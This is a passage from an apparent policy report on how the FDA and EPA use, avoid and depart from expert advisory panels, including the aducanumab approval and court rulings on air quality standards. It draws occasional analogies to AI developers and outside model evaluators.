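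The FDA's choice of which drugs to send to a panel can raise or lower its rate of agreement with its advisers. If it decides the easy cases alone and sends only the difficult ones to a panel, the published rate will be lower than it would be across all drugs. But the agency can raise the rate by avoiding votes it expects to lose. Suppose it wants to approve 20 disputed drugs and can tell that a panel would support 15 of them and oppose 5. If it asks about all 20 and approves them all, it has followed its advisers 75% of the time. If it asks only about the 15 and still approves all 20, the rate rises to 100%, although its decisions are the same.

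The available figures can't show how often the FDA avoids consulting a panel, but there are individual examples. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine panel declined to support a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later, the agency authorised the dose without reconvening the panel. In 2025 an FDA official scheduled a panel on deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Her superior, Vinay Prasad, reportedly cancelled it, and the agency then refused the treatment, according to BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*. An agency can therefore avoid a panel whether it is leaning towards approval or refusal.

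*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of the research, takes the harsher view that the FDA uses panels to gain public legitimacy and, to protect its reputation, avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals. The counts are equally consistent with that motive and with a short-staffed agency that finds meetings burdensome.

RAPS's *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say* describes one remedy, a proposal by researchers to set minimum requirements for when the FDA must consult a panel. They call this "a floor, not a ceiling". One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, also worked on the 2023 study and had resigned from an FDA panel in protest at the aducanumab approval, so he isn't neutral, but the argument doesn't depend on his neutrality. A rule about what happens after an expert finding has no effect if the decision-maker can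 prevent the finding. An AI developer that decides which models its evaluator may test, and when, could agree to be bound by every finding and still keep most of its freedom.

### Panels and departures in 2025 and 2026

The FDA held seven drug panels in 2025, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies that BioSpace reported. Jefferies found that the agency departed from three of the seven votes (43%), up from 16% between 2020 and 2024. The FDA approved UroGen's Zusduri (UGN-102) and GSK's Blenrep (belantamab mafodotin) after negative votes, and refused Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one.

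Seven votes are too few to conclude much from. If the FDA's underlying rate of departing from panel votes had stayed at 16%, three or more departures in seven would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. In the same year, the agency also followed a panel that had voted 10–1 against extending the antipsychotic Rexulti to post-traumatic stress disorder, according to Tristan Manalac's BioSpace story, which McKenzie later updated.

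That vote, in July 2025, was the last on a drug for nine months. In September, Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, complained that such panels were redundant and took "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". The investment bank Jefferies treated his remarks as a decision to phase the panels out. Tidmarsh resigned in November, but the FDA's practice remained consistent with such a decision until the following spring.

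Manalac's interviewees gave other explanations. Kristina Capiak of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little pointed to staff shortages and leadership turnover; the drug centre had had five heads in 16 months. Paul Romness, chief executive of the biotech company OS Therapies, thought the agency's push for faster reviews favoured its own staff, who could often decide before anyone could organise a public hearing. These explanations could all be true, and none requires a formal policy.

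Panels on individual drugs resumed on 30 April 2026 with the meeting on camizestrant and a second AstraZeneca drug, Truqap, which the panel supported 7–1. Prasad left at the end of that month, and Commissioner Marty Makary left in mid-May. Under their temporary successors, the FDA took RP1 and deramiocel to a panel in July. The panel voted 9–3 against deramiocel, mainly on its benefit for the heart. Capricor then sought approval based on arm function instead, which the panel had discussed more favourably, but the FDA refused again in November.

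The FDA's clearest departure from a panel vote in 2026 was its approval of camizestrant. Everson (2026) reported the approval on 8 September, a little over four months after the vote, in *AstraZenca’s Etcamah combination therapy given FDA Accelerated Approval for breast cancer*. AstraZeneca reports in *ETCAMAH® (camizestrant) in combination with a CDK4/6 inhibitor approved in the US* that the drug cut the risk of progression or death by 56% and lengthened the time before a second progression from 19.1 to 25.7 months. It remains uncertain whether patients live longer, which was the panel's main worry. The survival estimate favours the drug, but its margin of error runs from a 43% lower risk of death to a 30% higher risk.

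In three of the four departures in these two years, the FDA was less cautious than its panel. In most earlier departures within a year of the vote, it was more cautious. With only four cases, the reversal could easily be a coincidence, especially as the FDA had analyses of camizestrant that its panel had not seen.

The FDA's future use of panels depends heavily on who runs the agency. The recruitment drive of September 2026 suggests that officials then expected to hold more meetings. But on 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts expect the FDA to have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term. A new acting commissioner could again stop convening panels on individual drugs without changing any rule, as long as the agency keeps giving its reasons in approval letters.

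## The aducanumab approval as an override

The FDA accepted its advisory panel's main conclusion about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's antibody that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, but then approved the drug on a ground that it had told the panel it wasn't using. Critics often cite the approval as the plainest example of an agency ignoring its experts, but this overlooks the FDA's agreement with the panel. The approval is a good case for checking whether the FDA truly overrode its panel, because congressional investigators later obtained much of the internal record.

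### Two stopped trials and a second look at the data

People with Alzheimer's have plaques in their brains, which are clumps of a protein called amyloid beta. Aducanumab clears these plaques, and Biogen hoped this would slow the loss of memory and everyday function. The company tested the drug in two large trials of the same design, Study 301 (ENGAGE) with 1,647 participants and Study 302 (EMERGE) with 1,638.

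In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials after a futility analysis of their pooled interim results indicated that they were unlikely to reach their main goal. When the company later analysed the trials separately, with more data, the results conflicted. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 23% more slowly than those on placebo over 78 weeks, a difference of about 0.4 points on an 18-point scale of dementia symptoms. Study 301 showed no benefit.

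Biogen thought dosing explained the conflict between the two studies. Partway through the trials, it had raised the maximum dose for carriers of APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's, and patients in Study 301 had received fewer doses at full strength. The Study 301 patients who had received the most full-strength doses seemed to respond like the patients in Study 302.

Tristan Massie, the FDA statistician on the application, suspected that Study 302, the positive trial, was the misleading one. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* sets out his reasons. Treated patients in Study 302 declined at about the same rate before and after the dose increase, while the average decline in the placebo group rose from 1.51 to 1.75 points. That 0.24-point shift is more than half the claimed benefit. About a third of the high-dose group also developed swelling or small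 bleeds visible on brain scans. These patients could guess that they were on the drug because doctors had to pause their treatment, and the symptom scores relied partly on what patients and carers reported. Biogen replied that its own analyses found little effect from either problem.

### A joint briefing document and a split agency

By then the FDA was deeply involved in Biogen's analysis. According to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (House Committee on Oversight and Reform and Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2022), the agency and the company agreed in June 2019 to examine the data together. Over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, thought Study 302 might be "a home run". The statisticians raised concerns, and from about October 2019 the working group stopped inviting them.

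The FDA and a drug's maker normally write separate briefing documents for an advisory panel. For aducanumab, the FDA and Biogen wrote one together, which the agency had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had written to the company's section of the document. The FDA's statistics division saw the draft two or three days before its comments were due.

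An internal FDA review, finished eight days before the approval, found the contact with Biogen unusual but appropriate. It was more critical of the joint document, finding that it leaned towards approval and was the wrong format when the agency's own reviewers disagreed so much.

At the panel meeting, the neurology reviewers presented their favourable case, but Massie had no slot to present his dissenting analysis. The members had still read it in the FDA's background papers and found it convincing. Having access to it probably protected their independence more than any rule for running the meeting.

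### Four votes on 6 November 2020

The FDA usually wants two sound trials to show that a drug works, though one large and very persuasive trial can be enough. Because Study 301 was negative, Biogen's application depended on whether Study 302 was persuasive enough on its own. The FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) allowed committee members to answer yes, no or uncertain, and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* (2020) reports the votes of the 11 voting members.

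| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302 give "strong evidence that supports the effectiveness of aducanumab", when viewed "independently and without regard for Study 301"? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a small early trial, provide "supportive evidence" that the drug is effective? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen presented "strong evidence of a pharmacodynamic effect on Alzheimer's disease pathophysiology"? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
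| Given the exploratory analyses, Study 103 and the pharmacodynamic evidence, is it "reasonable to consider Study 302 as primary evidence of effectiveness"? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Some members objected to the questions themselves. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) quotes Michael Gold, the non-voting industry representative, who didn't see how anyone could "divorce" two trials with the same design. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the panel, called the presentation "terrifically one-sided".

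Press reports described a unanimous vote against approval. That fairly summarizes the members' views, but none of the four questions was whether the FDA should approve the drug. The third question, whether aducanumab affects the underlying disease process, was closest to the agency's later grounds for approval, and no member voted no on it. Members agreed that the drug removes plaque, but Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing* reported that they questioned whether this helps patients, because plaque removal correlated only weakly with slower decline.

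### A surrogate endpoint and a second route to approval

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the benefit patients care about. Blood pressure is one, since lowering it tends to prevent strokes. Caleb Alexander, another member of the panel, acknowledged in an interview with Healio (2021) that valid surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper. If the surrogate is invalid, a drug can improve the test result without helping the patient.

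Ordinary approval requires substantial evidence that a drug benefits patients. Accelerated approval allows the FDA to act earlier if the drug treats a serious disease, should offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments, and affects a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can remove the drug from the market if the trial doesn't confirm it.

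The surrogate for aducanumab was the reduction in plaque. But in November, Dunn had told the panel that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The agency had also found, in its 2018 guidance on early Alzheimer's, no sufficiently reliable evidence that a reduction in plaque would predict a benefit.

According to the House committees' account, the FDA's drug centre seriously considered accelerated approval only after an internal council of FDA experts gave unfavourable advice on ordinary approval on 7 April 2021. The centre never put the accelerated option to the council. Most of the senior officials who met on 26 April supported accelerated approval, including Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the drug centre. Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reports that Sylva Collins, who ran the Office of Biostatistics, argued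 that the evidence was too weak for any kind of approval, including accelerated approval.

Two days later the FDA told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval. The agency wrote to the panel's chair on 7 June, the day it approved the drug.

### The letter to the panel's chair

In that letter, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021), Dunn reports the fourth vote correctly and attributes it largely to the conflict between the two trials. He says that further discussion of this uncertainty led the agency back to accelerated approval, which was "not directly discussed" at the meeting because the focus there was on clinical benefit. He sets out the legal test and concludes that aducanumab meets it because there is substantial evidence that the drug reduces plaque, and this reduction is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. He also mentions the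 great need for treatments and assures the chair that the agency listened carefully to the members.

In the letter, Dunn explains clearly how the FDA could approve the drug after such a vote, but he replies poorly to the panel. The approval depended on the link between plaque and benefit, and he neither offers evidence for that link nor addresses the members' doubts about it. Describing the approach as "not directly discussed" is also an understatement, because he had personally told the members that the agency wasn't taking it. He doesn't explain why the FDA never reconvened the panel.

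Dunn didn't need to rebut the fourth vote, because the FDA agreed with it. In *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*, Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) wrote in July that they, like the panel, had concluded that the trial data alone didn't convincingly demonstrate a clinical benefit. The panel had considered whether the trials showed that aducanumab slows decline, but the FDA now asked instead whether the drug removes plaque and whether removing plaque probably slows decline.

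According to Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, FDA reviewers made an extensive effort in the agency's review documents to counter the panel's criticisms, partly with data from two other experimental Alzheimer's drugs. But the agency released those documents after the approval, when a reply from the panel could no longer affect the decision.

### The FDA's defence

The FDA had a stronger case than Dunn's letter suggests. Congress set the standard at "reasonably likely", and demanding proof that patients decline more slowly would turn accelerated approval into ordinary approval. Dunn and his colleagues point out that aducanumab clearly reduced plaque in all three trials. Earlier amyloid drugs had failed to help patients, but they had removed less plaque or none, so their failure didn't show that removing a lot of it was useless. The agency's pharmacologists compared several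 antibodies and found that greater plaque reduction was associated with slower decline.

Some of this evidence was published after the panel gave its advice in November 2020. Eli Lilly published trial results for its antibody donanemab in March 2021, and the full results of an earlier trial of lecanemab, from Biogen and its partner Eisai, appeared in April.

Delay also had a drawback, because people with Alzheimer's lose abilities that they don't regain. Many patients and relatives told the FDA that they would accept some uncertainty for earlier access. An agency that waits for certainty makes an irreversible choice for patients. Accelerated approval at least let patients who wanted the drug take it while Biogen ran another trial.

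Later evidence gave the surrogate some support. In September 2022 Biogen and Eisai announced that lecanemab had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. At a National Academies meeting some months later, the drug centre's leaders argued that the trial data would probably confirm their view of amyloid, according to Citeline's *Aduhelm Shows Need For More FDA Transparency On Approval Decisions, Surrogate Endpoints*. Lecanemab's success can't show that aducanumab works, but it makes the FDA's reliance on plaque removal look less reckless than it did in 2021.

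The defence is weaker where it relies on the clinical data. Dunn and colleagues argue, mainly from Study 302, that the trials gave "a strong suggestion of clinical benefit". The panel had rejected a very similar claim by 8 votes to 1. The FDA and its advisers therefore agreed that the evidence fell short of proof but disagreed about how strong it was.

The new data were also a reason for the FDA to consult the panel again. Seven members later wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency had offered no persuasive scientific basis for the surrogate. Endpoints News' *Alzheimer's adcomm members question FDA* summarises their argument that more than two dozen amyloid treatments had reached late-stage trials without showing a meaningful benefit. The members may have been too pessimistic, but the FDA should have let them examine the new evidence before it approved the drug.

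### Resignations, investigations and Medicare

An advisory panel cannot appeal an approval, delay it or force the FDA to hold another meeting. Its members can only complain in public or resign.

Three committee members resigned over the approval within weeks. BioSpace's *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval* quotes Joel Perlmutter, a neurologist, who objected that the FDA had ruled "without further discussion with our advisory committee". David Knopman, who had publicly criticised the trial evidence before the November meeting, refused to be part of "a sham process". Aaron Kesselheim, an expert on drug regulation, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

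Resignation is a poor sanction because it leaves the decision in place, works only through embarrassment, and removes the people most willing to object from the panel. In this case it at least added to a public controversy that others took up. Two House committees announced an investigation on 25 June 2021, and in August the health department's inspector general began a review of how the FDA uses accelerated approval. The inspector general's first report, in September 2022, covered companies that were late with their confirmatory trials.

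The House committees published their findings in December 2022, after an 18-month investigation involving more than 500,000 pages of documents. The FDA responded that frequent contact with companies is part of its job (Fortune, 2022). Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022) describes the investigation as the work of House Democrats, but the investigation's criticism of the joint briefing document draws heavily on the FDA's own internal review. The committees recommended that the agency keep better records of its meetings with companies, set a protocol for joint documents and update its Alzheimer's guidance. None of these recommendations would stop the FDA from changing the basis of an approval after an advisory committee vote.

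Payers had more power over aducanumab than the FDA's advisers did. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and hoped for peak sales of up to $18 billion a year. Several large hospitals and insurers declined to provide or cover the drug, and Biogen earned only $3 million from it in 2021. The company expected more than 85% of its target patients to be on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, but in April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to participants in approved studies. Biogen dismantled most of its sales operation within weeks and withdrew the drug in 2024. The confirmatory trial, which the FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to complete, ended without settling whether aducanumab helps patients.

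### Whether the FDA overrode its panel

The FDA went against its panel in the ordinary sense, because it approved a drug that the members thought was unproven. Strictly speaking, though, it didn't override the fourth vote. In that vote, the panel found that Study 302 couldn't serve as the primary evidence that the drug works, and the agency didn't use it that way.

The aducanumab approval is better described as a substitution than an override, because the FDA replaced the question its experts had answered with one they hadn't been asked. A substitution is worse in one respect, because the agency can sincerely claim to agree with its experts while doing what they advised against. An agency that overrides its panel has to defend the opposite answer to the same question, and outsiders can compare the arguments. A rule that attached consequences only to overrides would give decision-makers an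 incentive to change the question.

A new ground for approval isn't always an evasion, though. The FDA and Biogen had listed accelerated approval as an option in June 2019. Soon after the vote, Citeline's *Biogen’s Aducanumab* discussed whether the agency might use it, but described this as unlikely. An Alzheimer's researcher in Boston, commenting on Alzforum's report of the meeting, proposed "some form of" conditional approval. If an agency finds a lawful route to a decision it believes is right, it should be able to take that route even if nobody raised it at a meeting.

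Knopman suspected that the FDA had settled on approval from the start. The published record doesn't prove him right or wrong, and a safeguard that required proof of bad faith would rarely apply. It is much easier to establish whether the experts had a chance to assess the grounds for the decision, and in this case they did not.

### Which safeguard would have changed the outcome

Making the four votes binding would probably not have stopped the approval. The FDA complied with the fourth vote as worded, and no other vote ruled out accelerated approval. A binding answer to "Should the FDA approve aducanumab?" would have blocked the approval, but the agency writes the questions and hadn't asked that one. Binding votes would give it even more reason to ask narrow questions. A binding vote on approval would also have held the FDA to a judgement made before the donanemab results, unless the panel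 could meet again.

A duty to explain would have made little difference either. The FDA sent its reasons to the panel's chair on the day of the approval, and Cavazzoni published them in *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*, acknowledging that the panel hadn't discussed accelerated approval. A loosely worded duty would have required no more. A stricter one might have made Dunn answer the members' doubts about plaque and explain his own statement in November. The letter would have been better, but the agency's reviewers had already prepared their rebuttals and its leaders were evidently satisfied with them.

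The remaining option is to require decision-makers to return to the panel before relying on a ground that the experts haven't considered. The FDA was considering the ground it later used for aducanumab by 28 April at the latest, 40 days before the approval. That left time for the usual 15 days' notice and a short, if rushed, meeting on the single question of whether a reduction in amyloid plaque is reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit.

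Judging by what seven members wrote afterwards, the panel would probably have voted no on the surrogate. The FDA could still have approved the drug, since this second vote would also have been advisory. But the agency had given up on ordinary approval after both the panel and the agency's internal council opposed it, which suggests that negative advice on the exact question did constrain the FDA. After a second no, it would have had to refuse the drug or openly contradict its experts on the surrogate. Of the three safeguards, a duty to return to the panel therefore had the best chance of changing the outcome while leaving the decision with the FDA.

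Such a duty needs a limit. Officials refine their reasons until the day they decide, so they would never finish if every new argument triggered it. The duty could apply only when the legal basis or the main evidence changes. Both changed for aducanumab, when the FDA moved from ordinary to accelerated approval and from evidence about patients' symptoms to evidence about plaque.

An AI developer could make the same substitution. In the hypothetical biological-weapons case, the developer could accept the evaluator's finding but announce that its existing safeguards meet the framework's higher standard, even though the evaluator hadn't examined them. It could then launch on schedule without overriding the finding. If the developer had a duty to return to the evaluator, the evaluator would have to examine the safeguards before the launch.

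## The duty to explain when the EPA departs from its clean air advisers

An outside scientific committee reviews the national limits on air pollution set by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Unlike the FDA, the EPA must publish its reasons if it departs from its committee's recommendations in any important respect. Anyone with the right to sue can then ask a court to decide whether those reasons are good enough.

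### The committee and the standards it reviews

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, requires the EPA to set national standards for widespread pollutants such as ozone and fine particles. Each pollutant has a primary standard, which protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and a secondary standard, which protects public welfare, including crops, wildlife, buildings and visibility. Each standard sets a numerical limit and specifies what to measure, how long to average the readings, and how to judge whether a place complies.

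Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) in 1977. The EPA's Administrator, who heads the agency, appoints its seven members. In a report for Congress, *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the members came largely from universities and private research institutes and had sharply criticised several recent EPA decisions.

The EPA must review each standard every five years. Its staff compile the scientific evidence and then, by custom, write a second paper on what the evidence implies for the standard. The committee reviews this work, sometimes with extra specialists, and writes to the Administrator with its recommendations.

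### What the statute requires

In *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set out the relevant provisions. Under section 109(d)(2), the committee recommends new standards and revisions "as may be appropriate". Congress therefore asks the scientists to recommend a standard as well as describe the evidence, and this combination later caused trouble.

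Section 307(d)(3) requires the EPA to summarise the committee's "pertinent findings, recommendations, and comments" when it proposes a standard. If the proposal "differs in any important respect from any of" the recommendations, the agency must add "an explanation of the reasons for such differences". Section 307(d)(6) repeats the requirement for the final rule.

The words "any of" mean the EPA can't meet the duty by agreeing with most of the advice. It doesn't have to explain trivial differences, because the duty covers only "important" ones, though people can disagree about what is trivial. The duty applies whether a standard is stricter or laxer than the committee wanted. The EPA must explain itself when it proposes a standard, so the committee can reply before the decision is final. The committee did so in March 2006, two months after the EPA proposed new standards for particles.

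The section doesn't say how good the explanation must be, and the committee can't delay a decision. The law leaves the air quality standard to "the judgment of the Administrator". The existing standard stays in force if the EPA does nothing, so a recommendation is not a presumptive finding. But it has more force than a purely advisory finding, because the agency can lose in court if it rejects the advice without adequate reasons.

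### Fine particles: 15 micrograms against 13 to 14

Fine particles are specks up to 2.5 micrometres across, mostly from burning fuel. Since 1997 the EPA had limited them to an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. In 2006 it lowered the separate daily limit from 65 to 35 but left the annual limit at 15, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. States and environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit decided the case in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009).

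The EPA and the committee disagreed mainly about which studies should inform the annual limit. The EPA used only studies of long-term exposure. The committee also relied on studies from eight Canadian cities, Phoenix, and Santa Clara County in California, which had found harm from short-term exposure in places where the annual average was below 15. The EPA replied that it didn't dispute these findings but thought it "more appropriate" to use short-term studies for the daily limit. In 1997 it had considered such studies relevant to the annual limit too.

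The judges held that this wasn't an adequate explanation. The committee had warned that some cities have fairly high pollution all year but rarely exceed 35 on a single day, so the new daily limit would do little for them. The EPA expected measures to reduce pollution on the worst days would also reduce it on ordinary days, as had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. But the study it cited attributed the improvement there to controls on other pollutants. The judges also thought the EPA had "too hastily discounted" two studies of children's lungs.

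The judges sided with the EPA on another question. The committee considered reliable a risk assessment that predicted 3,700 premature deaths in nine cities under the EPA's standards, assuming particles are harmless below 7.5 micrograms. An annual limit of 12 micrograms might have reduced that number by 80%. The EPA declined to rely on the assessment because the underlying studies hadn't settled whether such a harmless level exists. The judges accepted this explanation, though they had rejected the EPA's reasons for departing from the committee's advice on the earlier question.

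The court sent the annual limit back to the EPA but left it in force. It called the failure to explain "in principle a curable defect" and noted that striking down a weak limit would remove the protection it gave. The EPA didn't have to adopt the committee's range. It could disregard the short-term studies if it adequately explained why they were irrelevant to an annual limit.

The court also refused to consider anything written after the Administrator signed the rule. It ignored another letter that the committee sent shortly afterwards, on 29 September 2006, because he hadn't had it when he decided. It also ignored an argument that the EPA first made in its court brief. The EPA could defend the rule only with the reasons it had published, which gave it an incentive to work them out before deciding.

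### Ozone: 0.075 parts per million against 0.060 to 0.070

In March 2008 the EPA lowered its eight-hour primary ozone standard from 0.08 to 0.075 parts per million (ppm). The committee's ozone panel of 23 scientists had unanimously recommended 0.060 to 0.070 ppm. In a second letter, the committee said that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 0.070 ppm. Environmental groups and several states sued, arguing that the new standard was too weak, while Mississippi and industry groups sued, arguing that it was too strict. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges to the primary standard.

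Some of the most direct evidence came from experiments in which William Adams had 30 volunteers breathe ozone at several concentrations, including 0.08 and 0.06 ppm. The effects at 0.08 ppm were clear. At 0.06 ppm, no more than six of the 30 lost at least a tenth of their lung function, and one of the committee's scientists called the amount of data "pitiful". The committee's upper limit of 0.070 ppm fell between these two concentrations, in a range Adams had not tested. Population studies had found associations with illness at lower levels, but the EPA doubted that ozone alone was responsible.

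The judges distinguished between scientific and policy disagreements. If the EPA rejects the committee's scientific analysis, it must give "a sound scientific reason". European Union courts expect much the same of an institution that sets aside a scientific opinion. If the EPA accepts the science but chooses a different level of protection, it must explain its policy reasons, which judges review more leniently because experimental records can't prove them right or wrong.

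The committee had never specified whether it chose a limit of 0.070 because ozone harms people at that concentration or because that limit would leave a suitable margin of safety. It had also acknowledged scientific uncertainty about what level would fully protect health. The court therefore treated the choice between 0.070 and 0.075 as a policy judgement and deferred to the EPA.

The EPA would probably have lost if the committee had been more precise. The committee had referred only to declining certainty below 0.075 and had made no specific scientific determination about 0.070. The judges wrote that if it had concluded that harm was likely at 0.070, the EPA's failure to give a scientific answer would have been "unacceptable". An expert judgement that harm was likely despite the gaps in the data would have been enough to require that answer.

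The two rulings also covered secondary standards, so the court examined four departures from the committee's advice.

| Standard | Committee's recommendation | EPA's decision | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, health (annual) | 13–14 micrograms | 15 | Sent back |
| Fine particles, visibility | 20–30 micrograms, averaged over 4 or 8 midday hours | Same as the health standards | Sent back |
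| Ozone, health | 0.060–0.070 ppm | 0.075 ppm | Upheld |
| Ozone, vegetation | A seasonal total of 7–15 ppm-hours | Same as the health standard | Sent back |

The EPA lost on visibility and vegetation mainly because it had never determined how much protection the public welfare needs, which the Act requires it to do separately. It also answered the committee poorly. To defend its visibility standard, it pointed out that 27% of counties would fail it, against 24% for one version of the committee's standard. It relied on this similarity even though the committee had warned that it was "a numerical coincidence". Under six other versions within the committee's range, between 47% and 85% of counties would have failed.

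### The line between science and policy

Lazarus (2013), a Harvard law professor, considers this distinction decisive in the ozone case. He sees nothing in the ruling to suggest the court would have struck down a limit of 0.070 either. If he is right, the court would have accepted either the committee's upper limit or the EPA's number, and the Administrator's choice between them determined the standard.

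There is a good argument for the distinction. A specialist in lung disease knows better than an Administrator what ozone does to an asthmatic child, but has no special authority to decide how much risk the country should accept. The Administrator answers to an elected president and so arguably should make that choice. However, Congress had asked the committee to recommend a standard, which requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. The committee did what the statute asked, and its recommendation then carried less weight because it contained a policy judgement.

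Advisers can partly protect themselves by stating their scientific conclusion separately from the limit they recommend. The agency can answer "the limit should be no higher than 0.070 ppm" by saying it prefers a different margin of safety, but it has to discuss the evidence to answer "adverse effects are likely at 0.070 ppm." This works only if the scientists can honestly draw the stronger conclusion, and the committee may have been unable to because there were no Adams results between 0.06 and 0.08 ppm.

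Uncertainty thus gives the decision-maker room to regulate or to hold back. The ozone ruling let the EPA stop short of its advisers' range because the evidence was uncertain. In the particle case, farming groups argued that the EPA shouldn't limit coarse dust in rural areas because nobody had shown it to be harmful. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit, reasoning that uncertainty about the danger didn't establish that the dust was safe.

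An AI evaluator would be in a similar position to the ozone panel if it reported only that it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A developer with a duty to explain could accept that finding and reply that the remaining risk is tolerable. If the evaluator also wrote that it thought the model had more likely than not crossed the threshold, and gave its reasons, the developer would have to explain what was wrong with that estimate.

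### What the duty achieves

The duty puts the advisers' case and the agency's answer in one public record. Congress intended judges to use that record, and opponents can challenge a standard by showing that the agency's explanation fails. They don't have to prove that the standard is unsafe, which is hard when courts defer to the agency on science. Oren (2013) concludes in *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels* that an agency can disagree with its scientific advisers but must do so rationally.

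It's harder to tell how much this duty adds. Courts already set aside arbitrary decisions under general administrative law, and they consider more than the committee's views. Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) notes that the judges in the particle case also gave weight to the opinions of the EPA's own staff, whom the political leadership had overruled. The judges in the ozone case described the duty as an "added layer of stringency". In the particle case, the judges cited the EPA's failure to meet the duty alongside other failures, so the agency might have lost even without it.

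Following the committee's advice also protects an agency in court. When Mississippi argued that the EPA had no good reason to tighten the ozone standard at all, the court cited the committee's unanimous view that nothing in the science justified keeping the old one. The law firm Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) repeats its author's earlier claim that agreement with the committee is "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for a standard to survive in court. The ozone standard survived without the committee's agreement, so agreement isn't necessary. It is more plausibly sufficient, which makes control of the committee valuable.

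Neither ruling gave the people who wanted stricter health standards a lower limit. The particle ruling came 28 months after the EPA issued its rule. The ozone ruling took more than five years, although the duty to explain wasn't the main cause of the delay. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ozone NAAQS Litigation Group et al. v. EPA*, the case was on hold from March 2009 while the government considered changing the standard, a plan it dropped in September 2011.

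The EPA's numbers applied throughout the lawsuit. A bad override challenged this way still takes effect on schedule and is corrected only after the court rules. That delay may be tolerable for a standard that lasts for years, but an AI developer could release and retire several models before a court ruled on the first.

### Replacing the panel instead of overriding it

The duty applies only when the EPA departs from its committee's advice, and the Administrator appoints the committee. An Administrator who expects unwelcome advice can therefore replace the members and hope that the new ones agree with him. If they do, he has nothing to explain and can cite their support to defend his decision in court, whereas openly overriding the old committee would have exposed the agency to a lawsuit over its reasons.

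Three administrations in a row have made wholesale changes to the membership of the EPA's clean air advisory committee, beginning with President Trump's in 2017 and 2018. The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* reports that some of the members appointed then came under scrutiny for ties to industry. Critics alleged that the chair, Louis Anthony Cox, had taken money from a major oil lobbying group for his own research.

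In 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's Administrator, dismissed every member. According to Enviro-Net, he said he was correcting irregularities in how the agency had recently run its committees and returning to a balanced group of experts. Two of the seven people he then appointed, though not Cox, had served under Trump, which is some evidence that he wasn't simply removing the other side's scientists.

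The EPA (2024) announced another set of members on 27 September 2024. Four months later, on 28 January 2025, they learned by email that the new administration was "resetting" the committee and the EPA's broader Science Advisory Board (Michigan Public, 2025). According to E&E News' *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*, the dismissals came before the new Administrator, Lee Zeldin, had arrived. The EPA later said it wanted to reverse the "politicization" of both bodies under Biden. Each administration has justified its dismissals as repairing damage done by the previous one.

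The committee then had no members for more than a year, so the EPA would have had no new advice to depart from. In spring 2026 the EPA named Cox as chair again, with six new members, for terms running to 2028. Two of them work for state air pollution agencies, and Zeldin said he wanted to give the states a stronger voice.

Another of the six is a retina surgeon, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *EPA Appoints New CASAC*. In *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee*, the National Association of Scholars praises Cox and another appointee, Stanley Young, as eminent and acknowledges that both are associated with it. It also questions whether it was legal for the Biden administration to fire Young from the Science Advisory Board in 2021.

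Before the committee met on 22 July 2026, two nonprofits and a group of former members asked the EPA to add a panel of specialists for each pollutant, in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members' Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026). They also wanted members with strong credentials in fields such as toxicology and epidemiology. The request for specialist panels is reasonable whoever is in power, since seven people can't cover all the relevant fields, and the 2006 ozone review had 23 people.

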